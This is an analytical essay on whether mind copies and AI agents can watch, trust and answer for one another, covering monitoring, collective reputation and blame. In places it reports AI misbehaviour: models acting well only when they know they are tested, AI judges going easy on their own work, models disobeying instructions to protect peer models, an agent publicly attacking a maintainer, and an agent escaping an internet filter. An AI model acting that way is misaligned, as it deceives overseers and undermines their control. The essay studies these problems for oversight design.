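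The lender can exclude poor people too. About 12 per cent of the Thai groups said the bank had struck names from their original list, and common reasons included having too little income or property. In the new Philippine villages, loan officers hesitated to lend without guarantors. Dropping joint liability might therefore let more people join groups but leave some villages without a lender.

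## Would copies watch one another well?

Copies would start with an advantage over neighbours or business partners, because each would know the others' character by knowing its own. But they would also share the same weaknesses, and a copy may not notice mistakes that it would make itself. In human groups, monitoring depended on what members knew about one another, how much effort watching took, whether they could punish or choose their partners, and whose side they took when a member harmed an outsider. Copies would do better on some of these than on others.

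### Knowing the other member

East-1 knows East-2's mind from the inside only up to the day they parted. Shulman argues that a clan could learn much more about a mind's character than any memory provides. Before copying a saved mind, the clan could run it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the running software to see where its loyalties lie. Every copy would then begin with the loyalties the tests had found.

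Suppose the clan saves a snapshot of East and puts 1,000 temporary copies made from it into different staged situations, each with a chance to steal. If none of them steals, the chance of theft in a situation of that kind is probably below about 0.3 per cent. No employer could test a human applicant like this, because she would remember the earlier tests. But the result covers only the situations the testers thought of, and a copy that realised it was being tested might behave well for that reason.

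Test results also go out of date as copies gain experience, so Shulman would keep deleting the copies and restarting them from the tested file. For longer jobs, the clan could save a new file once a copy had learned what it needed, but would have to test that file too, since it would contain new experiences.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a clan of short-lived copies would innovate much less. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. If the clan lets specialists develop, their values may change along with their skills, and he thinks finding and removing the differences in values could take a lot of resources.

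Nora's clan would face the same choice. A bookkeeper who restarts every morning can't slowly talk herself into fraud, but she won't remember last week's client call unless somebody wrote it down.

### The cost of watching

A Qing magistrate would have needed a year and a half to question each of his headmen once. Copying minds could end such shortages of inspectors, and Shulman imagines a state with one watcher for every resident.

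The watchers still need hardware. Suppose competition has pushed wages down to twice the cost of running an em. A full-time watcher for every worker would then use up everything the worker earned beyond its own running costs. A watcher that checked one hour's work in fifty would cost only 1 per cent of the wage, and that might be enough to catch forged invoices, since they stay in the books.

Watching also intrudes on people's privacy. Hanson's isolated police copies would intrude less, because they report only whether they have found a violation. If East-1 sent such a copy of itself through East-2's letters and accounts, the love letters would stay private. But nobody could question the inspector afterwards, and an inspector that wanted to protect East-2 would only have to give the wrong answer.

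Shulman describes an arrangement that could help, though he designed it for treaties between countries that distrust each other. Each inspection team has members from both sides' lineages, and every member has its own way to raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. The members are regularly reset to their saved states, so they keep no secrets they could use against the country they inspected. A clan could likewise pair East-1's inspector with a copy from another lineage.

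### Would a copy see the mistake?

Suppose each copy misses one bookkeeping error in five. If their misses were independent, three copies checking the same books would together miss fewer than one error in a hundred. But if half of each copy's misses come from something Nora never understood, such as a tax rule, every copy will miss the same 10 per cent of errors, however many copies check the books.

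The closest evidence comes from language models, which developers already use to review other models' work. Two instances of one model have the same weights, as two new ems would start with identical brains. But nobody knows whether human copies would share blind spots as much as instances of a model do.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a single model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come because that model was more able, not because it was different. Some of the records are unverified.

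It isn't clear how different a watcher has to be from the agent it watches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture. Yet according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers share about as many mistakes as judges from one provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes also become more alike as models become more capable. If that continues, hiring a watcher from another lineage will help software agents less over time.

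Watchers can also simply be bad at judging work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave current coding agents finished code without saying who had written it, and asked whether it was correct. The agents were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. When they worked through chains of 20 requests with no outside check, they completed 51 per cent of the chains. Telling them when a request had failed and giving them one chance to repair it raised this to 59 per cent.

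For Nora's clan, the equivalent of that message would be a bank statement or a phone call to the client, since neither depends on how a copy of Nora thinks.

### Would a copy be too lenient?

A watcher who sees a fault may still excuse it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions, such as code changes or the forwarding of confidential emails, for correctness or risk. The models rated an action either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where the action appeared as their own.

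In one coding test, a fresh reviewer rated a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 92 per cent when the model rated its own change in its next reply, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the change in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and 0 when it had leaked them itself.

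Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from continuing the conversation in which the model had acted, and a fresh conversation largely avoided it. This is encouraging for using copies to watch one another, because East-2 checking its own books is like a model continuing its own conversation, while East-1, who took no part in the forgery, is more like the fresh reviewer.

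A fresh instance may still prefer work that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers measured favouritism by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

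Every model favoured itself, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample of 200 questions, showing the authors' names reduced the average gap from 1.24 to 1.15, so the models were probably responding to a familiar style or standard. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

The bias may extend to other models in the same family. Models ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside models did, though that figure includes models judging their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, separates bias towards a model's own answers from bias towards its family's. In nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen models, the judge showed a bias towards the other model's answers.

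Some apparent favouritism is confusion. A model that got a question wrong may not know which answer is right, and may choose its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the other model's answer as often as its own, it wasn't favouring itself.

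Only 10.4 per cent of the favouritism measured by earlier methods remained after this check. On one multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5 per cent chance of being the better answer, almost the same as it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 32B gave its own wrong answers a 67.6 per cent chance, 17.1 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

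Confusion can't explain all of the favouritism that Ansari and colleagues found in newer models. A confused judge's rankings drift towards the middle of the list, so it should rank its own excellent answers lower than other judges do. The panel ranked Claude Opus 5's answers best, but Claude Opus 5 placed them about one place higher than the other judges did. Doctors haven't finished ranking the answers, so the other judges may not have been right either.

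East-1 might therefore approve accounts set out in an odd way because it would have set them out the same way, whereas a stranger would have asked about it.

### Penalties and partners

The headman of a Chinese household group risked having his house burnt down if he reported a bandit. Copies could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on penalties before anyone had a reason to object. Hanson points out that ems can accept the terms of their lives before they exist, including their starting resources and the condition that they end when they can no longer pay to run.

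Just before the split, East could agree that both successors would open their books to each other every month, and that one who refused would lose its share of the common fund. Both successors would live under the terms, so East would have no reason to favour either. Hanson thinks that contracts, property rights and trade could cheaply provide most of the coordination that Shulman expects from shared values.

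Such a promise may be harder to keep than to make. Someone might happily stake their savings on staying loyal to a copy who thinks exactly as they do, then regret it ten years later when the copy has different aims.

Copies also have little choice of partners. In group lending, safe borrowers can choose one another and leave the risky ones to form their own groups, but copies are all equally risky when they are made. The important choice comes earlier, when somebody decides whose mind to copy, because if the tests miss a flaw in Nora, every possible partner has it.

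### Would copies stay loyal to one another?

Shulman gives a reason for a clan's founder to strengthen loyalty among its members. If Nora cares equally about East and West, she will do better if they also care about each other. He also cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation, where a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But that view concerns a person's own survival, and someone who expects to survive as East may still feel little for West.

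In online forum discussions about being copied, some people say they would treat a copy as an equal. Others expect their generosity to fade, because a copy who helps another remembers what it gave up and never feels the benefit. Such a copy might still cooperate for mutual gain, as friends do.

A more violent quarrel is possible if the original keeps the money, the family and all the legal rights. The copy then has a motive to take the original's place, the original can guess this, and the copy knows that the original has guessed. Each may decide to attack first. Giving the copy its own rights and announcing its existence would remove much of the motive.

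Forum users also point out that people tend to imagine their copies as their own best selves. Someone who agrees that a copy should end after one day may feel differently after waking up as that copy. This is a problem for Shulman's deletion scheme, which requires the copy to keep consenting.

A quarrel inside the clan can have some benefit for the shipping firm, because a copy that no longer likes East-2 has less reason to hide the fraud. A loyal copy may help to cover it up. East-1 remembers the same debts and rude clients, so it may sympathise with East-2's motive. Human groups sometimes resist the authorities together, and a clan of copies might do the same.

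Loyalty need not depend on being copies. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that AI models sometimes disobey their instructions to protect another model, especially if that model is cooperative. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference between how models protected AI peers and how they protected human colleagues.

Copies that had spent time apart would know less about one another and might be less willing to cover for one another. West-1 parted from East-2's line a year before East-1 did, so it knows less about East-2's habits than East-1 does, but it may have less sympathy for East-2 and may have learned something about fraud that neither East copy knows. Hanson expects copies trained for the same work to coordinate somewhat better than other ems because they share values. But those copies are also the most likely to regard a shared bad habit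 as normal.

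## What does one copy's conduct say about the others?

A client deciding whether to keep trusting West-1 can learn more from East-2's fraud than from a stranger's, because both copies began as Nora. How much more depends on how many copies there are, how many had the same chance to steal, and when the two copies diverged.

### One copy, or one in ten thousand

Suppose one clan in a hundred has a fault, such as a habit of excusing small thefts, that dates from before the first copying point. Each year, a copy from a faulty clan has a 20 per cent chance of misbehaving, and a copy from a sound clan has a 0.1 per cent chance. If you know nothing about a clan, the chance that any one of its copies will misbehave is about 0.3 per cent a year.

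If you hired one copy from each of 100,000 clans, about 200 copies from the 1,000 faulty clans would misbehave, along with about 99 from the 99,000 sound ones. So if you hire one copy and it misbehaves, the chance that its clan is faulty is 200 in 299, or 67 per cent. Any other member of that clan then has about a 13 per cent chance of misbehaving next year, some 45 times the original risk.

Suppose you know the records of all 10,000 copies in a clan, and only one misbehaved. A sound clan of that size would normally have about ten offenders and a faulty one about 2,000, so this clan is almost certainly sound.

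| Copies whose records you know | Offenders | Chance that the clan is faulty | Risk from any one copy next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 45% | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 21% | 4% |
| 25 | 1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

How one copy's misconduct affects trust in the others depends on how many copies have been checked, because each clean record is evidence against a shared fault. One offender among 25 copies leaves trust in the group about the same, and one among 100 raises it.

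Newspapers report frauds and not honest accounts, so they usually leave out the denominator. In a sound clan of 1,000 copies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one misbehaves in a given year, and in a faulty clan of the same size it is practically certain. A reader who learns only that some copy of Nora committed a fraud should raise her estimate that the clan is faulty from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If she reasons as though she had hired the offender herself, she will put it at 67 per cent. This mistake could give large clans a bad reputation just because they have more copies.

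### Branches and opportunities

East-2 may also have learned to cheat after leaving the others. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the fault began with Nora, a 30 per cent chance that it began during East's year at work, and a 50 per cent chance that it began during East-2's own six months. East-1 then has a 50 per cent chance of having the fault and about a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving each year. West-1 has a 20 per cent chance of having the fault and about a 4 per cent chance of misbehaving each year. If both West copies then have a clean year, the chance that the fault began with Nora falls to about 14 per cent.

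The clan could test these guesses if it had kept the old files. It could start copies from Nora's original scan, put them in East-2's position, and see whether any forged invoices. If none did, the cause would probably be something that happened after the scan.

The denominator should also include only copies that had a similar opportunity. If only five of the 10,000 copies ever handled a client's money unsupervised, and one of those five stole it, the second row of the table applies, not the last. The other 9,995 may be honest, but they never had the same chance to steal.

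Software agents running on the same model may handle millions of ordinary requests well and then all fail on the same unusual one. Their clean records are weak evidence of how they would handle a situation none of them has met.

### How a bad name outlives the people who earned it

Suspicion can also change how people behave. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) shows how new members of a group can suffer for what earlier members did, long after those members have left. The theory applies to groups in which outsiders see each member's record imperfectly. If outsiders saw every record clearly, they could ignore the group's reputation, and if they saw none, no member would gain by behaving well.

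In the 1993 draft, Tirole describes three kinds of people: those who never cheat, those who always cheat, and opportunists, who do whatever benefits them most. Each person meets a new client each period, and the client offeither a valuable job that requires trust or a safer, less valuable one. The client may discover that the person has cheated before, but doesn't know how long they have been working.

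Here is an example with invented numbers:

- Among bookkeepers, 40 per cent never cheat, 10 per cent always cheat, and 50 per cent are opportunists. Each year a tenth of them leave, and newcomers with the same mix of characters replace them.
- If a bookkeeper has ever cheated, each new client has an even chance of finding out.
- Clients hand over full control of their accounts only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that the bookkeeper will be honest. Otherwise they offer supervised work, which pays $40,000 a year less.
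- Cheating brings in $15,000 a year in either job.
- Bookkeepers value money a year from now at 85 per cent of money today, partly because they may have left by then.

If the opportunists are honest, a client who has heard nothing bad about a bookkeeper can be 94 per cent sure that she won't cheat, and hands over the accounts. An opportunist who began cheating would gain $15,000 a year, worth $100,000 today. But from next year half her clients would find out, and she would lose an average of $20,000 a year, worth $113,000 today, so she stays honest.

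If the opportunists all cheat, a client can be only 55 per cent sure of a bookkeeper with no known offences. No bookkeeper then gets full control, so bookkeepers gain nothing by being honest. The same population can therefore stay mostly honest or mostly corrupt.

Suppose the bookkeepers start out mostly honest, but for one year cheating becomes so profitable that every opportunist does it. The next year the profits return to normal. The opportunists who cheated keep cheating, because their records can't get any worse, and clients can be at most 62 per cent sure that a bookkeeper they have heard nothing bad about will be honest. Even if every opportunist who joined later were honest, it would take until the eighth year for enough of the old cheats to leave that clients could be 80 per cent sure.

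A newcomer in the first year after the scandal therefore faces seven years of supervised work whatever she does. A record of cheating can't hurt her until those years are over, so the present cost of that record falls from $113,000 to about $43,000. Cheating is still worth $100,000, so she cheats. The next year's newcomers face the same seven years and make the same choice, so the clients' suspicion stays justified even after everyone involved in the original scandal has left.

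If the authorities stopped all cheating for just one year, newcomers in the following year would still expect six more years of suspicion and would still be better off cheating. With these numbers, the crackdown would have to last six years to work. Tirole presented this in the draft as an example, not a general law, and the published article gives the exact conditions under which a group can recover.

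The trap depends on clients not knowing who is new. If they could see that a bookkeeper had arrived after the scandal, they could judge her by what newcomers are usually like. A dated record of copying would likewise help a copy that the clinic made from Nora's scan after East-2's fraud, but not a copy of East-2 itself, which would start with the fraudster's habits.

Tirole also considers firms whose customers can't see which worker made a product. Workers then behave well because the firm may fire them. But a firm with a bad reputation earns less, so its workers lose less by being fired, and the only way to recover may be to fire everyone, including the honest workers. A clan could do something similar by ending all its copies and restarting from an archive made before the misconduct began. It would lose everything the honest copies had learned since.

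### Stereotypes that make themselves true

A group can also have a bad reputation without a scandal. Suppose a better job is worth an extra $10,000, training for it costs $4,000, and employers can't see who has trained. They use a test that 90 per cent of trained workers and 30 per cent of untrained workers pass. If employers promote everyone who passes, training raises a worker's chance of promotion by 60 percentage points, which is worth $6,000, so she trains. But if employers believe that people from her group rarely train, they assume those who pass were lucky and promote none of them. Nobody in the group then has a reason to train, which makes the employers' belief true.

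Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, ask whether a rule that favours such a group would break the circle. It might, if it made training worthwhile, but employers might also meet the requirement by promoting untrained members, which would again leave members little reason to train. Coate and Loury prove that, under such a policy, two groups that start with the same abilities can end up with different skills, so that employers are right to see one as less productive.

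The laboratory evidence is more encouraging. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) easily reproduced most features of the theory's good outcome, but their participants didn't behave as the theory predicts for the bad one. A law that forbade clients to judge copies by lineage could raise the same problem, because it might remove a clan's reason to pay for audits that prove its honesty.

### Innocent sellers who lost customers

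Companies have often lost sales because of someone else's wrongdoing. In 2008 a scandal broke out over Chinese milk products contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) used customs records and official inspection reports to compare the contaminated dairies with the rest. Relative to the national trend, export revenue fell by 84 per cent at the contaminated firms and by roughly 54 per cent at the others.

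Firms that the inspectors cleared did no better than firms they never inspected, so foreign buyers either didn't know the results or didn't believe them. The losses were smaller in countries where people were better informed about who was involved. New exporters suffered more than established ones, as one would expect if buyers rely on the group's reputation when a seller has little record of its own.

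American toy makers had a similar experience in 2007, after more than 200 recalls of children's products. Most of the recalled toys came from China and contained too much lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25 per cent less at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. The comparison is imperfect because toy fashions change quickly. But a general slump is an unlikely explanation, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose.

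Freedman and colleagues found that toy recalls cut a manufacturer's sales of the types of toy involved by about 30 per cent, but no sign that the recalls hurt its sales of dissimilar toys. Buyers seem to have judged the risk by type of toy more than by manufacturer, perhaps because many didn't know who made what. Similarly, East-2's fraud might do more harm to an unrelated em bookkeeper than to a copy of Nora who teaches the piano.

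The losses can be large even when customers know the companies well. According to *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2019), the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal reduced BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart's combined sales in the United States by about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the loss came from damage to the reputation of German carmakers, and some from buyers turning away from diesel.

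These studies measure what innocent sellers lost, but not whether buyers were wrong to avoid them. Dairies in one country may share suppliers, and an inspection can miss a problem. Copies have much more in common than dairies in one country do, so their customers would have better grounds for caution.

### Starting again under a new name

East-2 could try to escape its bad name by moving to another city and calling itself Rose. People do this online when they abandon an account with bad reviews and open another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study what happens when people can easily get new names. People can still cooperate widely if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a good record.

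Suppose a cheat can take $5,000 from a client and start again under a new name for free. Cheating and starting again would be profitable unless newcomers lose at least about $5,000 through poor treatment before clients trust them with that much. Honest newcomers lose the same amount, because clients can't tell them apart from cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better in a large population where people meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes.

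A fee for each new name would discourage cheats without mistreating newcomers, but it would keep out people who have little to gain from joining, including many ems who earn barely enough to run. Another solution is to give each person one free name that they can't replace. That works only if somebody can say what counts as one person, which is hard when a person can become a thousand copies overnight.

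In a Sybil attack on a computer network, one party runs many false identities to outvote honest users or give itself good reviews. A clan could do the same with members who are separate minds. If East-2 made 1,000 copies of itself, each could write references for the others and pass any test for fake identities. A client should therefore treat 1,000 references from one recent branch as little better than one.

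### What a register of descent would do

A register of descent would record each copy's parent, when it was copied, and the saved file it came from. It would establish lineage, as witnesses and scribes established membership of a medieval town. A client could look up Rose and find that East-2 had made her a week after the fraud. The inherited reputation that Leibo and colleagues propose for software agents needs a record of this kind.

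The register could be voluntary. Copies from clans with good reputations would show their entries to get better terms, and clients would begin to have doubts about any copy that didn't. A copy with no entry could still start on worse terms and earn trust, like any other newcomer.

A register that listed only descent and offences would make the denominator problem worse, because clients would see every fraud in a lineage and none of the honest years. To be fair to West-1, it would also have to show how many copies were working, in what kinds of job, and for how long. That is a lot of private information, and a clan with something to hide would leave copies out, as Chinese households left out members. The companies that run the hardware could report new copies more reliably, though a dishonest clan might buy its own machines.

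### Model, version, wrapper and operator

Software agents need something similar before anyone can keep score of them. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, propose a reputation system for contributors to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and offer to improve. Volunteers who maintain these projects increasingly receive changes written by AI agents, and must decide whom to trust. Before the system can rate an agent, it has to distinguish four things:

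- the model family
- the particular version in use
- the wrapper, meaning the software that turns the model into an agent
- the operator, the person or organisation that runs it

An updated version of the paper describes a February 2026 case in which a coding agent built on OpenClaw, an agent program, sent a maintainer poor code. When he rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The fault might have lain in the model, the wrapper's instructions, or an inattentive operator. A score that doesn't separate these causes might punish a careful operator for somebody else's bad wrapper.

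Separate records would often make it possible to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the wrapper around it. Suppose 10,000 agents run on one version of a model, and 50 of them use the same wrapper. If three agents misbehave and all three use that wrapper, the rate of misbehaviour is 6 per cent among agents with the wrapper and zero among the rest. The wrapper, or the way people use it, is then the most likely cause. If the three were scattered at random among the 10,000, there would be little reason to blame the wrapper.

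The four records also change at different speeds. An operator may run the same agent for years while the developer replaces the model underneath it, so a good record may belong to a version that no longer exists. Kalu and colleagues therefore want each version to have its own reputation, with a way to revoke it. To stop a bad agent from returning under a slightly different name, they mention digital signatures and tests that identify a model from its answers. They haven't yet tested the system.

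*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) divides an agent's record by task and by how thoroughly the work was checked. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate. Another has completed only 50, with an 88 per cent success rate, but has also done 30 security audits, which experts checked by hand, with an 85 per cent success rate. A client who needs a security audit should hire the second agent, although a single overall score would favour the first.

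Agents in this system also put up collateral, which they lose if they do badly. New agents might have to put up more, or begin with low-risk tasks. Chishti and colleagues leave open how demanding these requirements should be. Their proposal is untested and doesn't cover agents that share a model. If both agents in the example ran on the same weights, a serious failure by one would be a reason to check the other, regardless of their separate records.

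### Stopping every instance because of one

A developer may also have to decide what to do about many agents after one of them misbehaves. For example, if an agent in a training run gets past a filter meant to block its internet access, the developer could stop that run, suspend every instance of the same model, or suspend all its most capable models until it knows more.

Pausing copies can make sense even when most of them are probably safe. Suppose suspending a copy costs $1,000 and its misconduct would do $100,000 of harm. At a risk of 0.3 per cent, the expected harm is $300, so the copy should keep working. At 13 per cent, it is about $13,000, so the copy should stop until someone finds the cause. The developer would also need to count how many other agents had faced the same filter and left it alone.

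Suspending all the most capable models makes more sense if the developer doubts its barriers as well as one model's character, because any capable agent behind the same filter could use the same gap. Concern about that one model's character alone would make the suspension hard to justify. The developer could end the pause once the gap was closed, even if nobody yet knew why the first agent had used it.

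## Are copies who did nothing to blame for one copy's act, and may they be made to pay?

East-2's fraud may give a client good reason to distrust West-1, but it doesn't show that West-1 did anything wrong. Blame and payment are also separate questions. A father who pays for a window that his daughter broke isn't guilty of breaking it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in his 1968 essay "Collective Responsibility" that liability can pass from one person to another but guilt cannot. Hannah Arendt agreed in a reply to him, writing that people can be liable for things they haven't done but can't be guilty of things they took no part in.

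A court could therefore find West-1 innocent and still make it pay, but it would need a reason that didn't depend on blame.

### Is a copy the same person as the original?

Many people believe we can deserve blame only for what we ourselves have done. That rule is hard to apply to East and West, Nora's first two copies. If both were strictly the same person as Nora, they would also be the same person as each other, yet East can have a headache while West feels fine.

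On one common view, a person survives only if exactly one later mind continues theirs, so neither of Nora's two successors is Nora. The philosopher David Lewis suggested instead that there were two people all along, who shared one mind until it split. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, treats a person as a type that can have many instances, like a novel with many printed copies. Derek Parfit argued that strict identity matters less than psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be strong or weak.

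If blame follows the person, or the connection in Parfit's case, these views give different verdicts:

| View | Theft before copying | Planned before, carried out by one copy after | Decided on by one copy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a sole successor is the same person | Neither copy is to blame | Only the thief | Only the thief |
| Two people shared one mind | Both | Both for the plan, one for the theft | Only the thief |
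| Copies are instances of one person | Both | Both for the plan, perhaps both for the theft | Perhaps all of them |
| Connection matters, not identity | Both, but less as they change | Both for the plan, one for the theft | Only the thief |

Other philosophers tie a person to a living body, and on that view Nora died in the scan and her copies are not to blame for anything she did. In a 2020 survey cited in Effingham's *Fission theories of Original Guilt* (2022), 44 per cent of philosophers accepted a psychological account of personal identity and 40 per cent preferred a rival account.

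### A theft before the copying

Suppose Nora stole $50,000 from an employer a year before her scan, and both of her copies remember it. On the first view in the table, neither copy is to blame. But if the clinic had started only East, East would have been Nora and therefore guilty. So on this view, East is innocent only because the clinic also started West.

Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, thinks nobody should escape punishment through a technicality such as dividing into two people. In his example, surgeons divide a killer's brain between two new bodies, producing two people, Lefty and Righty. If only Lefty had survived, he would have deserved the killer's punishment, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could change what Lefty deserves.

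Parfit asked whether, if the killer deserved 20 years in prison, each successor should serve 20 years or only ten. Dividing the sentence has odd results, because if the killer became 100 people, each would serve only 73 days. Under Pummer's argument, each successor deserves the full 20 years. This is also odd, because after ten rounds of splitting in two, 1,024 people would together deserve 20,480 years for one killing.

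Pummer finds a further problem when people fuse. Suppose Angela deserves 20 years for a murder, Barbara deserves 15 for another, and they fuse into one person, Carol, who should presumably serve between 15 and 20. If a million people who each deserved 20 years fused with Barbara, the resulting person should serve longer than Carol, since a shorter sentence would be too light for a million of the people who fused. But the million could all be copies that Angela became a few seconds earlier. The resulting person would then deserve a longer sentence than Carol, although nobody had done anything else wrong. Pummer concludes that we have some reason to doubt that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their punishment helps nobody.

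*There's No Need to Rethink Desert* replies that people deserve punishment for particular acts. The million copies of Angela all answer for the same murder, so the merged person answers for two murders in total, as Carol does. The paper accepts that each copy deserves the full sentence. Noonan (2025), in *No reason to doubt desert*, instead defends the belief in deserved punishment by denying that the number of people who deserve the longer sentence matters.

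A person need not be less to blame because others took part. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that when a group pushes a boulder off a cliff onto a car, each person who joins in reduces the others' causal contribution but not their blame.

A debt is different, because the employer lost $50,000 and should get back $50,000, not $100,000. Pummer suggests that each successor might owe an equal share. Luck can reduce what people owe, as when a lender forgives a loan, but it can't reduce the punishment they deserve. East and West could therefore each deserve the full blame but owe only $25,000. If West couldn't pay, it would seem fair to ask East for the rest, since East would have owed the whole sum if it had been the only copy.

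A copy can also be at fault for how it responds to the theft. *Time slice agency and moral responsibility (2015)* argues that even if each of us were a series of short-lived agents, the later ones could be complicit in what the earlier ones did, or liable for it. If East remembers where Nora hid the money and says nothing, East is helping to conceal a theft, whoever committed it.

Parfit thought that a criminal who is now only weakly connected to the person who committed the crime might deserve less punishment, or none. On this view, both copies would bear nearly all of Nora's guilt on their first day. Thirty years later, West could deserve more punishment than East if West still boasted about the theft and East's character had changed.

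The weakness of this view is that it rewards people for getting rid of the connection. Effingham imagines that Shannon commits a terrible crime and then pays a surgeon to erase her memory. He thinks it natural to hold the resulting person to account, unless one already believes that memories and character make someone the same person.

More drastically, an em could steal on Tuesday, end itself, and leave instructions to restart the file it saved on Monday. The theft was never part of the Monday copy's history, so the copy hasn't forgotten it. In Pummer's version of the Angela story, Angela has committed a murder, and a machine gives Barbara false memories of committing it, exactly like Angela's own. He argues that Barbara doesn't deserve Angela's punishment, because her memories don't come from having committed the murder. By that reasoning the Monday copy is innocent of Tuesday's theft,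 though it may already have been planning it.

### A plan that one copy carries out

Pummer discusses a man who knows he is about to split into two people, Lefty and Righty. He intends that Lefty will rob a bank and that Righty will write a cheque to a malaria charity, and both do so. Pummer thinks that if Righty deserves punishment at all, it is because he continues from the person who formed the plan, or because he knew about the robbery and warned nobody. The robbery is evidence that the plan was serious, but Lefty's going through with it doesn't change what Righty deserves.

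Suppose Nora decides before her scan that whichever copy gets a job at the shipping firm will forge invoices and share the money. East gets the job. What West deserves depends a good deal on what it does next:

- If West waits for its half, it is an accomplice, and nobody needs a theory of personal identity to say so.
- If West wakes up, finds the plan repellent and warns the firm at once, it resembles someone who thought about stealing and changed their mind.
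- If West drops the plan but keeps quiet, it is at fault for its silence. It knows, as hardly anyone else could, that East woke up with the same plan.

Effingham considers it very plausible that a person can be guilty of someone else's act only if they could have prevented it. West meets that condition from the moment it wakes up, but that alone doesn't make West guilty.

Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that someone who intentionally sets up the conditions for another person's free act, and so causes it, can be fully to blame for it. Nora would then be to blame for the forgery even if East is somebody else and chose freely. This is a problem for the view that only a sole successor is the same person. On that view, Nora ended when the clinic made two copies, so nobody is left to blame for the planning, though two people remember doing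 it.

A plan also has to be more than a passing thought. If Nora had only noticed that the firm never checks its invoices, both copies would know how to cheat it without having inherited an intention to do so.

### A choice made after the copying

East-2 thought of its fraud only after the last split, and on nearly all the views it alone is to blame. As Pummer points out, each copy continues the original, but the copies don't continue one another, so nothing one copy does after the split can affect what another deserves.

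Walker's view has more trouble with this case. If all the copies are instances of one person, then West-1 is an instance of the person who committed the fraud. An essay by Carboncopies, which also treats identity as a type, says that identical copies become different types once they diverge, so West-1 would not be to blame. But East and West also diverged from Nora, so the theory would need another reason to blame them for her theft. *Punish no clone (2023)*, a commentary on Walker's paper, discusses the type theory's difficulties and proposes an alternative based on Parfit's ideas.

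The other copies might share some blame because of what they did themselves. Suppose they had often joked in their messages that large firms never miss small sums. The philosopher Larry May argues that people who help create a climate of racism bear some responsibility for racist violence they took no part in. By the same reasoning, copies who made theft seem normal would bear some responsibility for the fraud, although less than East-2.

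A clan with rules and officers might also be at fault as a body, for example if it cancelled its audits to save money. That wouldn't settle whether a particular member was to blame. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, holds that a group's moral responsibility belongs to the group and can't be divided among its members. The sceptics she discusses think only individuals can bear moral blame. On either view, a copy that had voted to keep the audits would not be to blame.

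### Is a copy that would have done the same just as bad?

The strongest argument for blaming the other copies is that they would have done what East-2 did. East-1 and East-2 had the same character when they parted. If East-1 would have forged the invoices at East-2's desk, it is innocent only because it worked at a different one.

Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of luck in "Moral Luck" (1979). We blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk driver who meets nobody on the way home, although only luck separates them. Luck also affects the situations people face. A man who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become an officer in a concentration camp if he had stayed in Germany.

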